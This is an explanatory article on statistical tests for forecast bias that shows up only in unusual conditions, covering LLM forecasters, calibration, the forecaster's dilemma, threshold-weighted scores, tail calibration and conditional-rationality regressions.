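# Testing AI forecasters for bias that appears only in unusual conditions

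## How can a forecaster be right on average and biased when conditions are unusual?

A forecast is a statement about something not yet known, such as next year's inflation, tomorrow's temperature, or the chance that a government falls before the summer. Economists and meteorologists have long compared forecasts with what happened. Researchers have recently begun to do the same with forecasts from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

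For a numerical forecast, the *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so an error of +0.5 means that the forecast was 0.5 too low. Luck affects every outcome, so evaluators can learn little from a single error. They look instead for *bias*, an expected error that differs from zero. A weather service whose temperature forecasts are one degree too low every day has a bias of +1 degree. A service that misses by three degrees, equally often in each direction, has no bias, even though its errors are larger.

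Bias can hide inside an average. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 inflation forecasts, 90 of them in ordinary conditions and 10 while financial markets are in turmoil. The ordinary ones have a mean error of +0.1 percentage points and the others a mean error of −0.9. The sum over all cases is

90 × 0.1 + 10 × (−0.9) = 9 − 9 = 0,

and the mean error is exactly zero. An evaluator who looks only at that mean finds nothing wrong. A user who consults the forecaster during turmoil gets a figure that is, on average, almost a full point too high. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, attach this warning to the standard test of the mean error: it can miss a systematic lean when positive and negative errors offset each other. Bias can also stay out of sight without any offsetting. If 990 ordinary forecasts have a mean error of zero and 10 unusual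 ones a mean error of −0.9, the overall mean is −0.009, which few people would notice.

This matters in practice because people seem to rely on forecasts more in bad times. Loh and Stulz (2018), in *Is Sell‐Side Research More Valuable in Bad Times?*, found that stock analysts' revisions move share prices more in bad times than in good ones. Households similarly pay more attention to inflation when it is high. Using American survey data for 1978 to 2024, Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, estimated that people revise their inflation expectations by 0.18 points after an error of one percentage point when inflation is below about 4%, and by 0.35 points when it is above. This estimate measures attention to inflation rather than to published forecasts, so it supports the point only indirectly.

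If a user of the 100 forecasts puts five times as much weight on each one made in turmoil, the user's weighted average error is about −0.26 instead of zero. Loh and Stulz also found that analysts' earnings forecast errors fell in bad times relative to the uncertainty they faced, so a bias in turmoil doesn't mean that forecasters generally do worse under stress. Whether a particular forecaster has such a bias needs to be tested, but the pattern does occur in practice. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita found that the European Central Bank's inflation projections were unbiased on average but too low when inflation was already high.

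### Unbiased on average, unbiased given what was known

Write e for the forecast error and E[e] for its expected value, the average over an endless run of cases. *Unconditional unbiasedness* is the property that

E[e] = 0.

*Conditional unbiasedness* is a stronger property:

E[e | information at forecast time] = 0.

The vertical bar means "given". In words, someone who knew everything the forecaster knew could not have predicted whether the forecast would be too high or too low. Economists call this property *forecast rationality*, optimality or efficiency.

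Conditional unbiasedness implies the unconditional kind, because an overall average is an average of group averages. With two groups in the proportions of the example,

E[e] = 0.9 × E[e | ordinary] + 0.1 × E[e | turmoil].

If both terms on the right are zero, the left side is zero too. The reverse is not always true, because +0.1 and −0.9 also give zero. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, also take expectations over the groups to show that, for forecasts that are whole probability distributions, conditional versions of calibration imply the unconditional ones.

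Whether a forecast is rational depends on the information the forecaster had at forecast time. In one of Gneiting and Resin's examples, the outcome varies around a value μ, which itself varies around zero from case to case. One forecaster sees μ and forecasts it. Another does not see it and forecasts zero every time. Both are unbiased given what they knew, though the second knew less. If the second forecaster is then shown μ but still forecasts zero, those forecasts are no longer rational, because the error averages +2 whenever μ is 2 and the forecaster could have known this.

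An evaluator cannot check a forecaster against everything the forecaster knew, so the evaluator picks one or more *state variables*, quantities known at the time of forecasting that describe current conditions, such as inflation or market volatility. A *regime* is a set of cases defined by a state variable, such as all forecasts issued while volatility is in its top tenth. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) points out that a test of this kind checks only a necessary condition for rationality, and that the result may depend on the variables chosen. For example, a forecaster who passes when the state variable is volatility may still fail when it is inflation.

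### What a test can establish

Real records are finite, so the mean error in any group will almost never be exactly zero, and the evaluator needs a rule for distinguishing bias from chance. A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the evaluator rejects only when the data would be very surprising if the claim were true. Here the null hypothesis might be that the expected error during turmoil is zero.

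The *size* of a test is the chance that an unbiased forecaster fails it. Seong and Lee use a size of 0.05, so about 5 in every 100 unbiased forecasters would fail. *Power* is the chance of detecting a bias that exists. A power of 0.8 against a bias of −0.9 means that about 80 in every 100 forecasters with that bias would fail. Power depends on the number of cases, and unusual cases are scarce. A forecaster who passes may therefore be unbiased, or there may be too few cases to detect the bias.

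More data does not always help. In the example of the 100 forecasts, the null hypothesis "the expected error over all cases is zero" is true. With a million forecasts in the same proportions, a sound test would still reject it only 5% of the time, the test's usual false-alarm rate. Detecting the bias requires testing a hypothesis about the unusual regime instead.

### Probabilities, quantiles and scores

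For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster states a probability, and the evaluator codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the error is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days for which a service announces a 10% chance of rain. Gneiting and Resin describe a calibrated forecast as one that a user can take "at face value". Calibration is valuable, but it does not rule out a hidden bias, because the check groups cases by the forecast and not by the state of the world. Suppose it rains in a town on 28% of winter days and 4% of other days. A service that announces 10% every day is almost perfectly calibrated over the year, but its forecasts are far too low all winter.

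A *quantile forecast* is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. If the 90% quantile for next year's inflation is 4%, inflation should have a 90% chance of being below 4%. Quantile forecasts can hide bias in unusual conditions, just as mean forecasts can. Suppose outcomes exceed the 90% quantile in 45 of 900 ordinary cases and 55 of 100 unusual ones. The overall rate is 100 in 1,000, which is the expected 10%, even though the quantile is far too low in unusual conditions.

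Two quantiles together give a range. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 LLMs for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, over 1,000 questions about quantities in the news. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time, so they were too narrow or badly placed. This alone does not show bias, because the true values that missed the ranges might fall above them as often as below.

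Evaluators usually compare forecasters by reducing each one's record to a score. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, so lower is better. Murphy (2026) notes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Somebody who believes that an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 from reporting 10%, and 0.10 from reporting either 0% or 20%.

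*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that a low Brier score does not by itself show how much information a model has drawn from each question, so it compares models with a forecast that ignores the questions' content. Rare events show why this comparison is needed. If each event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0115, so overstating the chance fivefold worsens the expected score by only 0.0016.

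A score also doesn't show where a bias occurs. Correcting the bias in both groups would lower the squared error of the 100 inflation forecasts by 0.09 on average, but an evaluator who sees only the total cannot tell that extra error from ordinary noise.

### What an LLM forecaster does

An LLM forecaster reads a question, usually with some background material, and returns a probability or a set of quantiles. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses the simplest setup, giving its models only a question from a prediction market (a site where people bet on events). The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also includes background on the question, summaries of retrieved news articles, instructions to give a short answer and a number between 0 and 1, and an explanation of how the answer will be scored.

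Murphy's system does its own research in up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down its current probability and the main evidence for and against, then either searches again or submits its answer. By default, the system runs this process five times for each question and averages the results. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) give models a written report on a simulated world, such as a city or an epidemic, and ask for five percentiles of a quantity, such as the number of new infections by a given day.

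With these arrangements, unlike with a central bank, the evaluator can inspect at least part of the "information at forecast time", because the text the model read is on file. The rest is whatever the model retains from training, which is much harder to list.

Small design choices can also create a bias that only shows in unusual cases. Murphy's system restricts each submitted probability to between 2% and 98%. This reduces the damage from a rash answer and hardly matters on everyday questions. But if an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the submitted forecast will be at least 20 times too high.

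### Three meanings of "unusual"

Writers on forecasting use words like "unusual", "rare" and "extreme" for both conditions and outcomes, which call for different tests. A stock market crash that follows ordinary conditions is an extreme outcome, and most forecasters would have given it a low probability. A quiet trading day in the middle of a panic is an ordinary outcome under unusual conditions.

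Sometimes "unusual conditions" means a state already known when the forecast is made, such as inflation at 8% or volatility at a ten-year high. The question is then whether the forecaster tends to err in one direction under such conditions. A rational forecaster's expected error is zero in any such state, so an average error clearly different from zero is evidence of bias, and users can correct for it when those conditions return.

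But the forecaster must have known the state when it made the forecast. Seong and Lee object to sorting forecasts by whether the economy was in recession, because South Korea's statistics office dates recessions only afterwards, so the country's central bank cannot know the label when it forecasts.

"Unusual" can also describe an event to which the forecaster gives a low probability, say a 2% chance that a dam fails within the year. Here the evaluator tests calibration at the low end of the scale by checking whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. The evaluator sorts cases by the forecast and then looks at the outcomes, the order recommended in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023).

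Lee and colleagues define a tail question by the event's true probability, not its forecast probability. The event must occur in some, but no more than 5%, of the replays of their simulated world. Nobody can observe the true probability outside a simulator. If a model gives 15% to an event whose true probability is 1%, it has made an error on a tail question, but an evaluator who collects only forecasts below 5% will miss this error.

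Finally, "unusual" can mean an *extreme outcome*, such as inflation reaching 10% or a market crash. Selecting cases by outcome shows what forecasters had been saying before the events that mattered most, but it is a poor test of bias. Nobody knew in advance which cases would be selected, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that even an ideal forecast can look flawed on a subset chosen this way.

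## Why not simply check the forecasts made before extreme events?

If people judge forecasts only after extreme events, a forecaster who always predicts disaster can beat one who honestly reports the odds. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma* and illustrate it with two cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. The scientists had not warned the public, and Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted them.

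*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) illustrates this with an invented flood model. Its developers show that it predicted the start of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency buys the forecasts and prepares for the next predicted flood, which never comes. The model had predicted ten large floods over a period when only three occurred, and nobody had reported the seven false alarms.

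Counting false alarms would expose that model. But selecting cases by their outcomes also makes good forecasts look biased.

### Why a perfect forecast looks too low

Suppose an economy is either calm or tense, and a forecaster always knows which. In calm years inflation is 1%, 2% or 3% with equal chances, so the best mean forecast is 2%. In tense years it is 3%, 5% or 7%, and the best forecast is 5%. Over 60 years, each possibility occurs ten times:

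| State | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| Calm | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Calm | 2 | 3 | +1 | 10 |
| Tense | 5 | 3 | −2 | 10 |
| Tense | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Tense | 5 | 7 | +2 | 10 |

The mean error is zero over all years and zero in each state. If an evaluator keeps only the years with inflation of 5% or more, the last two rows remain, and their mean error is +1. With a cut-off of 7%, it is +2. The mean error rises even though the forecasts are the same, because the evaluator has discarded the tense years in which inflation came in below the forecast and kept those in which it came in above.

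This happens with any threshold t that the outcome might or might not exceed. Let p be the chance of exceeding it, given what the forecaster knows. The ideal mean forecast is then

p × (mean outcome above t) + (1 − p) × (mean outcome at or below t).

An ideal forecast averages over possible outcomes both above and below the evaluator's threshold, so it must be lower than the mean of the outcomes above the threshold, which are the only ones the evaluator keeps. A central bank with ideal forecasts would therefore appear to have underpredicted inflation in the years when it turned out high. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, makes the same argument and adds that raising the threshold can never lower the mean of the remaining outcomes.

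### How predicting disaster wins

The simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how much this can distort a comparison. Each of their 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts 0. The "extremist" also knows μ but adds 2.5 every time. The table shows their mean squared errors over all outcomes and over the highest 5%, those above 1.64.

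| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over the full record but ranks first on the highest outcomes. Most of the variation is noise, so a very high outcome is usually due more to luck than to μ. The perfect forecasts average only y/3 among cases with outcome y. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, so the perfect forecaster's mean error there is about +1.4, while the extremist's is smaller in size, at about −1.1. The extremist also ranks first on these cases when the forecasters state whole distributions instead of single numbers.

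A forecaster who knows that only forecasts made before extreme events will be scored can exploit this. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and the evaluator computes Brier scores only when it happens. The honest forecast of 2% scores 0.96, while a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0. Over all cases, the expected scores are about 0.02 for the honest forecast and 0.98 for the forecast of 100%. Lerch and colleagues extend this to forecasts of a whole distribution. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, and the true density is g(y), the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y). When the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best strategy is to forecast as if outcomes below the threshold were impossible.

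The dilemma is worst where outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made μ account for most of the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. They name economics and seismology as fields where outcomes are hard enough to predict for the dilemma to be a concern.

Their test on real data compares models that forecast quarterly US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for whole distributions, where lower is better. For inflation in the current quarter, a flexible model whose coefficients and volatility change over time scored 0.143, against 0.167 for a simple model that holds both constant. But in quarters when inflation turned out above 0.98%, the flexible model scored worse, at 0.236 against 0.214. In these quarters, all four models in the study also seemed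 to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe. Only about a tenth of the 106 quarters were selected, so chance could also have reordered the models, and the simulation is stronger evidence.

There is some evidence that the dilemma also affects human forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010), cited by Lerch and colleagues, found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

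### Selecting on what was known beforehand

An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing cases using only information available before the outcome. In the inflation example, selecting the tense years gives errors of −2, 0 and +2, which average zero, as they should for a perfect forecaster. Selecting every forecast of 5% picks out the same years. If a simulator can compute an event's true probability in advance, the evaluator can also safely select cases by that probability.

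Studies that select by outcome can still be informative if they state what they measured. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) scores an AI weather system on 120 observed extremes of rain and temperature. The paper describes the result as performance given that an extreme occurred, and says this does not establish "calibrated rare-event probabilities". But comparing two systems this way can still favour the one that predicts extremes more often.

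Selecting forecasts by the conditions before an event tests how well a forecaster performs in those conditions. A flood agency may instead want to know how well a forecaster handles rainfall above 50 mm, whatever the conditions beforehand. The agency can measure this without discarding any cases.

### Scores that keep every case

A forecaster who states a whole distribution has implicitly answered a yes-or-no question for every value z, namely whether the outcome will be at or below z. Let F(z) be the probability the forecaster gives to "yes", and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these questions:

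CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, add a weight w(z) that is never negative:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This is the *threshold-weighted* CRPS (twCRPS). To focus on values above a threshold t, an evaluator sets w(z) to 1 above t and 0 below it. Because the weights apply to the questions rather than the outcomes, the evaluator fixes them in advance and scores every forecast. Each question's Brier score is proper, and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the twCRPS as the most widely used score of this type.

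Suppose inflation has a 20% chance of being 6% and will otherwise be 3%, and the evaluator cares about values above 5%. An honest forecaster has F(z) = 0.8 between 5 and 6. If inflation is 3%, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it is 6%, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecaster who is certain of 6% has an expected score of 0.80, and one who is certain of 3% has an expected score of 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the honest forecaster does best, and the one who is certain of 6% does worst because years without high inflation are scored too.

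In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again ranks last under the twCRPS for values above 1.64, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. The twCRPS also puts the flexible inflation model back ahead of the simple one.

Gneiting and Ranjan's *quantile-weighted* version starts from another way of writing the CRPS. Let q(α) be the forecast quantile at level α, so that q(0.9) is the 90% quantile. With a weight v(α) on each level, the score is

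2 ∫ v(α) (1{y ≤ q(α)} − α) (q(α) − y) dα,

where α runs from 0 to 1. A large weight near α = 1 emphasises the top of each forecast distribution, wherever that happens to lie. In a calm year the 95% quantile for inflation might be 3%, and in a crisis 9%, and both receive the same weight. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, consider this version generally less useful, because it singles out parts of the forecast rather than the outcomes people care about.

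Many forecasters issue only a single number, and for these Taggart (2022) proposed a threshold-weighted squared error. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. A physics-based weather model generally beat three AI models when scored only on record-breaking cases, but at longer lead times it came last on Taggart's score, which also counts false alarms. When the forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides, Taggart's score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, so a user who worries more about misses might reasonably prefer a different ranking.

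Weighted scores do not make up for scarce data either. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, meaning that very high values were fairly common. They compared a forecast that allowed for part of this tail with one that ignored it. As they raised the threshold, tests based on weighted scores chose the better forecast less often, and tests based on the twCRPS chose the worse one more often. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave such outcomes the least probability gets the best score.

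They conclude that weighted scores offer little gain in power over ordinary ones. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, however, reports that tests gain power in the region of interest when the score uses the exact outcome inside that region and otherwise records only that the outcome fell outside it.

### Tail calibration

A score can rank two forecasters without showing whether either underestimates extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for such underestimation that compares the frequency and size of extremes with the forecasts.

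To check the forecast frequency of extreme events, the evaluator takes all days, extreme or not, and divides the number of outcomes above a threshold t by the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave to exceeding it. If those probabilities add up to 20 over 1,000 days and the outcome exceeds t on 30 of them, the ratio is 1.5, so the forecaster gave too little probability to exceeding t.

For the size, the evaluator takes each outcome y above t and computes

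Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Z is the share of the forecast's probability above the threshold t that lies between t and the observed value y. Suppose t is 15 mm of rain, and a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 15 mm and a 2% chance of more than 25 mm. If 25 mm falls, Z = (0.98 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.8. When forecasts describe the size of extremes correctly, the values of Z spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means that extremes were larger than forecast.

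The formal definition combines the two checks. A forecast is tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1,

P(Z ≤ u and Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → u

as t rises towards the highest possible outcome. Here Y is the outcome and E[1 − F(t)] is the average forecast probability of exceeding t. Setting u = 1 recovers the check on frequency. In practice an evaluator has to stop at some finite threshold, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out.

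The check on size selects cases by outcome, but it compares those outcomes only with what the forecast implied about values above t, so an ideal forecaster passes. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every value above t passes too, so the check on frequency is also needed to catch that mistake.

Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The original forecasts came from 51 runs of a physics-based weather model and were poorly calibrated, especially at higher rainfall thresholds. Two statistical corrections made them much more reliable overall. One assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and the other used a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version still had tails that were much too light, while the other was close to calibrated there too. But the logistic version had a better average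 CRPS, by about 1%, so an evaluator relying on this usual score would have picked the forecast that was less well calibrated for heavy rain.

The better correction failed some of the tests. The p-value is the chance of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were calibrated. For the size of extremes, it was 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, and for their frequency it was 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 at the same thresholds. The highest threshold corresponds to roughly the top 0.5% of earlier measurements, or about 400 cases, so the 0.83 may partly reflect a shortage of data. The tests also treat all cases as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations.

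Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, can hold on average and fail in particular conditions. Allen and colleagues confirm this with a simulated forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every time. They therefore suggest checking tail calibration again within groups defined by information available at forecast time. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies tail calibration to AI weather forecasts.

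### What no score can tell apart

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score, weighted or not, forecasts with the wrong kind of tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible. This holds whenever there is a distribution with a heavier tail than the true one.

Brehmer and Strokorb's proof mixes a little of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose the chance of exceeding y is e^(−y) under the true distribution, G, and 1/(1 + y)² under the heavier-tailed one, H, and a forecaster reports a mixture of 99.9% G and 0.1% H. The expected CRPS is 0.5 for G and only about 0.00000003 worse for the mixture. But the mixture makes an outcome above 20 about 1,100 times too likely, and the ratio grows without limit further out. Allen and colleagues show that adding more scores does not help.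 Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that no score can reward an accurate report of the tail index, which describes how slowly the chance of ever larger outcomes declines.

*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that this weakness extends beyond scores for extremes, since a tiny admixture can also change a distribution's variance by any amount while hardly affecting its expected score. No method can judge a part of the distribution that the data never reach. If the 0.1% mixture were the true distribution, 100 outcomes would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one draw from H. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) instead builds scores from the largest observations in a sample. An evaluator who uses these scores to compare tail indices has to assume that the observed extremes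 already follow the pattern of the far tail.

Evaluators can still score less remote features of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb mention high quantiles and *expected shortfall*, the average outcome beyond a given quantile, which evaluators can score together with that quantile. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) gives a score that is strictly proper for a quantile and the whole distribution beyond it. An evaluator can therefore check whether a forecaster's 99% quantile for inflation is right, provided the record is long enough for some outcomes to exceed it.

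## How do conditional-rationality tests find a bias confined to one regime?

Economists look for a hidden bias by testing whether anything known at forecast time predicts the forecast errors. The simplest test uses none of this information, and the others differ mainly in which information they add.

### The mean error and the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

The mean-error test, which Seong and Lee credit to Holden and Peel (1990), treats each error as a constant plus noise, e = μ + u, and tests whether μ = 0. The evaluator divides the mean error by its standard error, which measures how much the mean varies by chance, and rejects unbiasedness at the 5% level if the ratio is above about 2 or below about −2.

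A bank that forecasts inflation every quarter, four quarters ahead, issues several forecasts before it learns of an oil shock that will affect all of them. Neighbouring errors therefore tend to have the same sign, and an evaluator who treats them as independent will overstate the evidence of bias. Evaluators usually correct for this with the Newey–West standard error, which allows for correlation between errors that are close in time.

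Of the 100 inflation forecasts described earlier, 90 have a mean error of +0.1 and 10, made in turmoil, have a mean error of −0.9. Their overall mean error is zero, so the test statistic is zero whichever standard error is used, and the test cannot detect the bias.

The *Mincer–Zarnowitz regression* (1969) adds one piece of information, the forecast itself. The evaluator regresses outcomes y on forecasts f,

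y = α + βf + u,

and tests whether α = 0 and β = 1. Subtracting f from both sides gives

e = α + (β − 1)f + u,

so the regression checks whether high forecasts come with different errors from low ones.

This regression can reveal the bias in turmoil only if the forecasts differ between regimes. If the forecaster always says 2% in ordinary conditions and 4% in turmoil, the fitted line has α = 1.1 and β = 0.5. The expected error is then 1.1 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.1 for a forecast of 2% and 1.1 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.9 for a forecast of 4%, which are the true biases. But if the forecasts are spread over the same values in both conditions, they carry no information about the regime, so the regression gives α = 0 and β = 1 and the forecaster passes.

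The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts show how the two tests can disagree. For forecasts made four quarters ahead, Seong and Lee estimated a mean error of +0.13 points, well within the range of chance (p = 0.76). The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on the same 26 forecasts gave α = 1.56 and β = 0.42, and rejected rationality with a p-value below 0.01. On these estimates, inflation exceeds a forecast of 2% by 0.4 points on average and falls short of a forecast of 3.5% by about 0.5 points. The average forecast was 2.46%, close to the level at which the expected error is zero.

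### Adding the regime to the regression

If the evaluator already suspects a particular regime, the direct approach is to put it in the regression:

e = μ + θd + u,

where d is 1 in the regime and 0 elsewhere. The bias is μ outside the regime and μ + θ inside it. For the 100 forecasts, μ = +0.1 and θ = −1.0.

One hypothesis to test is that the forecaster has no bias in either state (μ = θ = 0). A weaker one is that the bias is the same in both states (θ = 0). A forecaster who is always half a point too low violates the first but satisfies the second, so rejecting μ = θ = 0 does not by itself show that the bias depends on the state.

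Evaluators usually test the joint hypothesis with a *Wald statistic*, which measures how far the estimates are from the null hypothesis relative to their uncertainty. If the errors in the example are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the statistic is

90 × 0.1² + 10 × (−0.9)² = 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.0.

With two restrictions, an unbiased forecaster's test statistic exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. This forecaster's statistic is above that threshold, so it fails the test. Nine tenths of the statistic comes from the ten forecasts made in turmoil.

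Seong and Lee applied the method to the Korean forecasts, setting d according to whether inflation was above the Bank of Korea's published target when the bank made the forecast. The mean-error test had found no significant bias in the inflation forecasts at any horizon from zero to four quarters. With d added, the joint test did not reject unbiasedness at zero, two or four quarters ahead, but it did at one and three (both p-values below 0.01). At those two horizons, the bank forecast too much inflation when inflation was below target and too little when it was above. The three-quarter result rests on 15 forecasts made when inflation was below target and 10 made when it was above. Newey–West corrections are unreliable in samples this small, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

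### Any function of what was known

All these regressions are special cases of one condition. Let h be any quantity that the evaluator can compute from information available at forecast time. If the forecast is rational, then

E[h × e] = 0.

This follows because h is already fixed when the forecaster issues the forecast. Given what was known then, the expected value of h × e is h times the expected error, and a rational forecaster's expected error is zero.

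Conversely, every violation of rationality shows up for some h. If the expected error given known information is b, and b is not always zero, the evaluator could in principle choose h = b. Then E[h × e] = E[b²], which is positive, so the condition fails. The difficulty is finding such an h. The mean-error test uses h = 1, the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression uses 1 and f, and the regime regression uses 1 and d.

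The evaluator chooses q such functions, averages each product h × e over the record, and combines the averages in a Wald statistic. If the forecaster is rational, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom in large samples, which gives the critical value.

Giacomini and White (2006) based their comparison of forecasters in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* on a condition of this kind. In the working-paper version, they warn that if the evaluator leaves out the relevant variable, the test may have no power against the problem that matters. Adding many weak or irrelevant variables also reduces power, because it dilutes the relevant ones. An evaluator therefore needs a reason to include each variable, such as a belief that a forecaster handles recessions badly.

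### Comparing two forecasters

Giacomini and White ask whether known information predicts which of two forecasters will do better. For each case the evaluator computes a loss for each forecaster, such as the squared error, and takes the difference ΔL. The null hypothesis is

E[ΔL | information at forecast time] = 0.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, writes the test as a regression of ΔL, the difference between two forecasters' losses, on variables known the day before. The review also notes that with only a constant, this regression gives the older Diebold–Mariano test, which compares average losses.

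The average can hide a difference between forecasters just as it hides a bias. Let forecaster A have a mean squared error of 1.0 in 90 ordinary cases and 2.8 in 10 cases of turmoil, and let B have 1.1 and 1.9. The differences are −0.1 and +0.9, and they cancel:

90 × (−0.1) + 10 × 0.9 = 0.

A Diebold–Mariano test detects no difference between the two forecasters, while a regression that includes a turmoil indicator can show that forecaster B is better in turmoil. Giacomini and White use this kind of regression to choose a forecaster. The evaluator enters today's conditions into the fitted regression and uses the forecaster with the lower predicted loss.

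The test compares the forecasters' losses, which do not measure bias directly. B might do better in turmoil because A is biased there, or because A's errors are larger in both directions. If both forecasters are 0.9 points too high in turmoil and otherwise equally accurate, their losses match and the test does not reveal the bias. To detect bias, an evaluator has to test the errors themselves.

There is also a problem with the null hypothesis. For squared errors and forecasts f and g,

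(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g).

Given what was known, the expected value of the right side is zero only if f = g or the expected outcome is exactly halfway between the two forecasts. If one forecaster predicts 2% and the other 3%, the expected outcome must be 2.5% for the expected value to be zero, and it must be halfway between them every time they disagree. So if either forecaster is rational, the null hypothesis is false whenever the two forecasts differ.

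In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) consider forecasts from statistical models that are re-estimated on a moving window of recent data. They argue that two such forecasts could have the same conditional expected accuracy only if the expected outcome followed the models' past estimation errors, and there is no reason why inflation should do that. They conclude that the test cannot properly compare such models.

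Their simulations compare two forecasters with the same expected squared error, one that averages the last three outcomes and one that always predicts zero. The outcomes are independent but skewed. With 100 forecasts, a constant-only version of the Giacomini–White test, run at a nominal size of 5%, wrongly rejected equal average accuracy 26% of the time. The loss differences are correlated over time, and the test omits the correction for this because its null hypothesis rules out such correlation. A Newey–West correction reduced the false alarms only to 20%. Splitting the record into two blocks and applying a t-test to the block averages reduced them to 6%.

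An evaluator can still test the weaker hypothesis that ΔL is uncorrelated with one chosen variable, such as the turmoil indicator, if the test corrects for correlation over time. This hypothesis can be true even when the two forecasters differ. Tests of a single forecaster's errors avoid the difficulty, because a forecaster who reports the expected outcome satisfies the null hypothesis exactly.

### When nobody knows where the regime begins

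The regime regression needs a boundary between regimes. An evaluator may suspect that forecasts go wrong when inflation is high but not know whether "high" starts at 2% or 4%. If they guess wrong, they mix the two groups and may miss the bias. If they try many boundaries and report the most striking result, they will find bias in unbiased forecasters.

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, estimate the boundary as part of the test. For forecast errors, their model is

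e = μ + θ × 1{S ≥ γ} + u,

where S is the state variable, γ is the unknown threshold, and 1{S ≥ γ} is 1 when S is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is μ = θ = 0.

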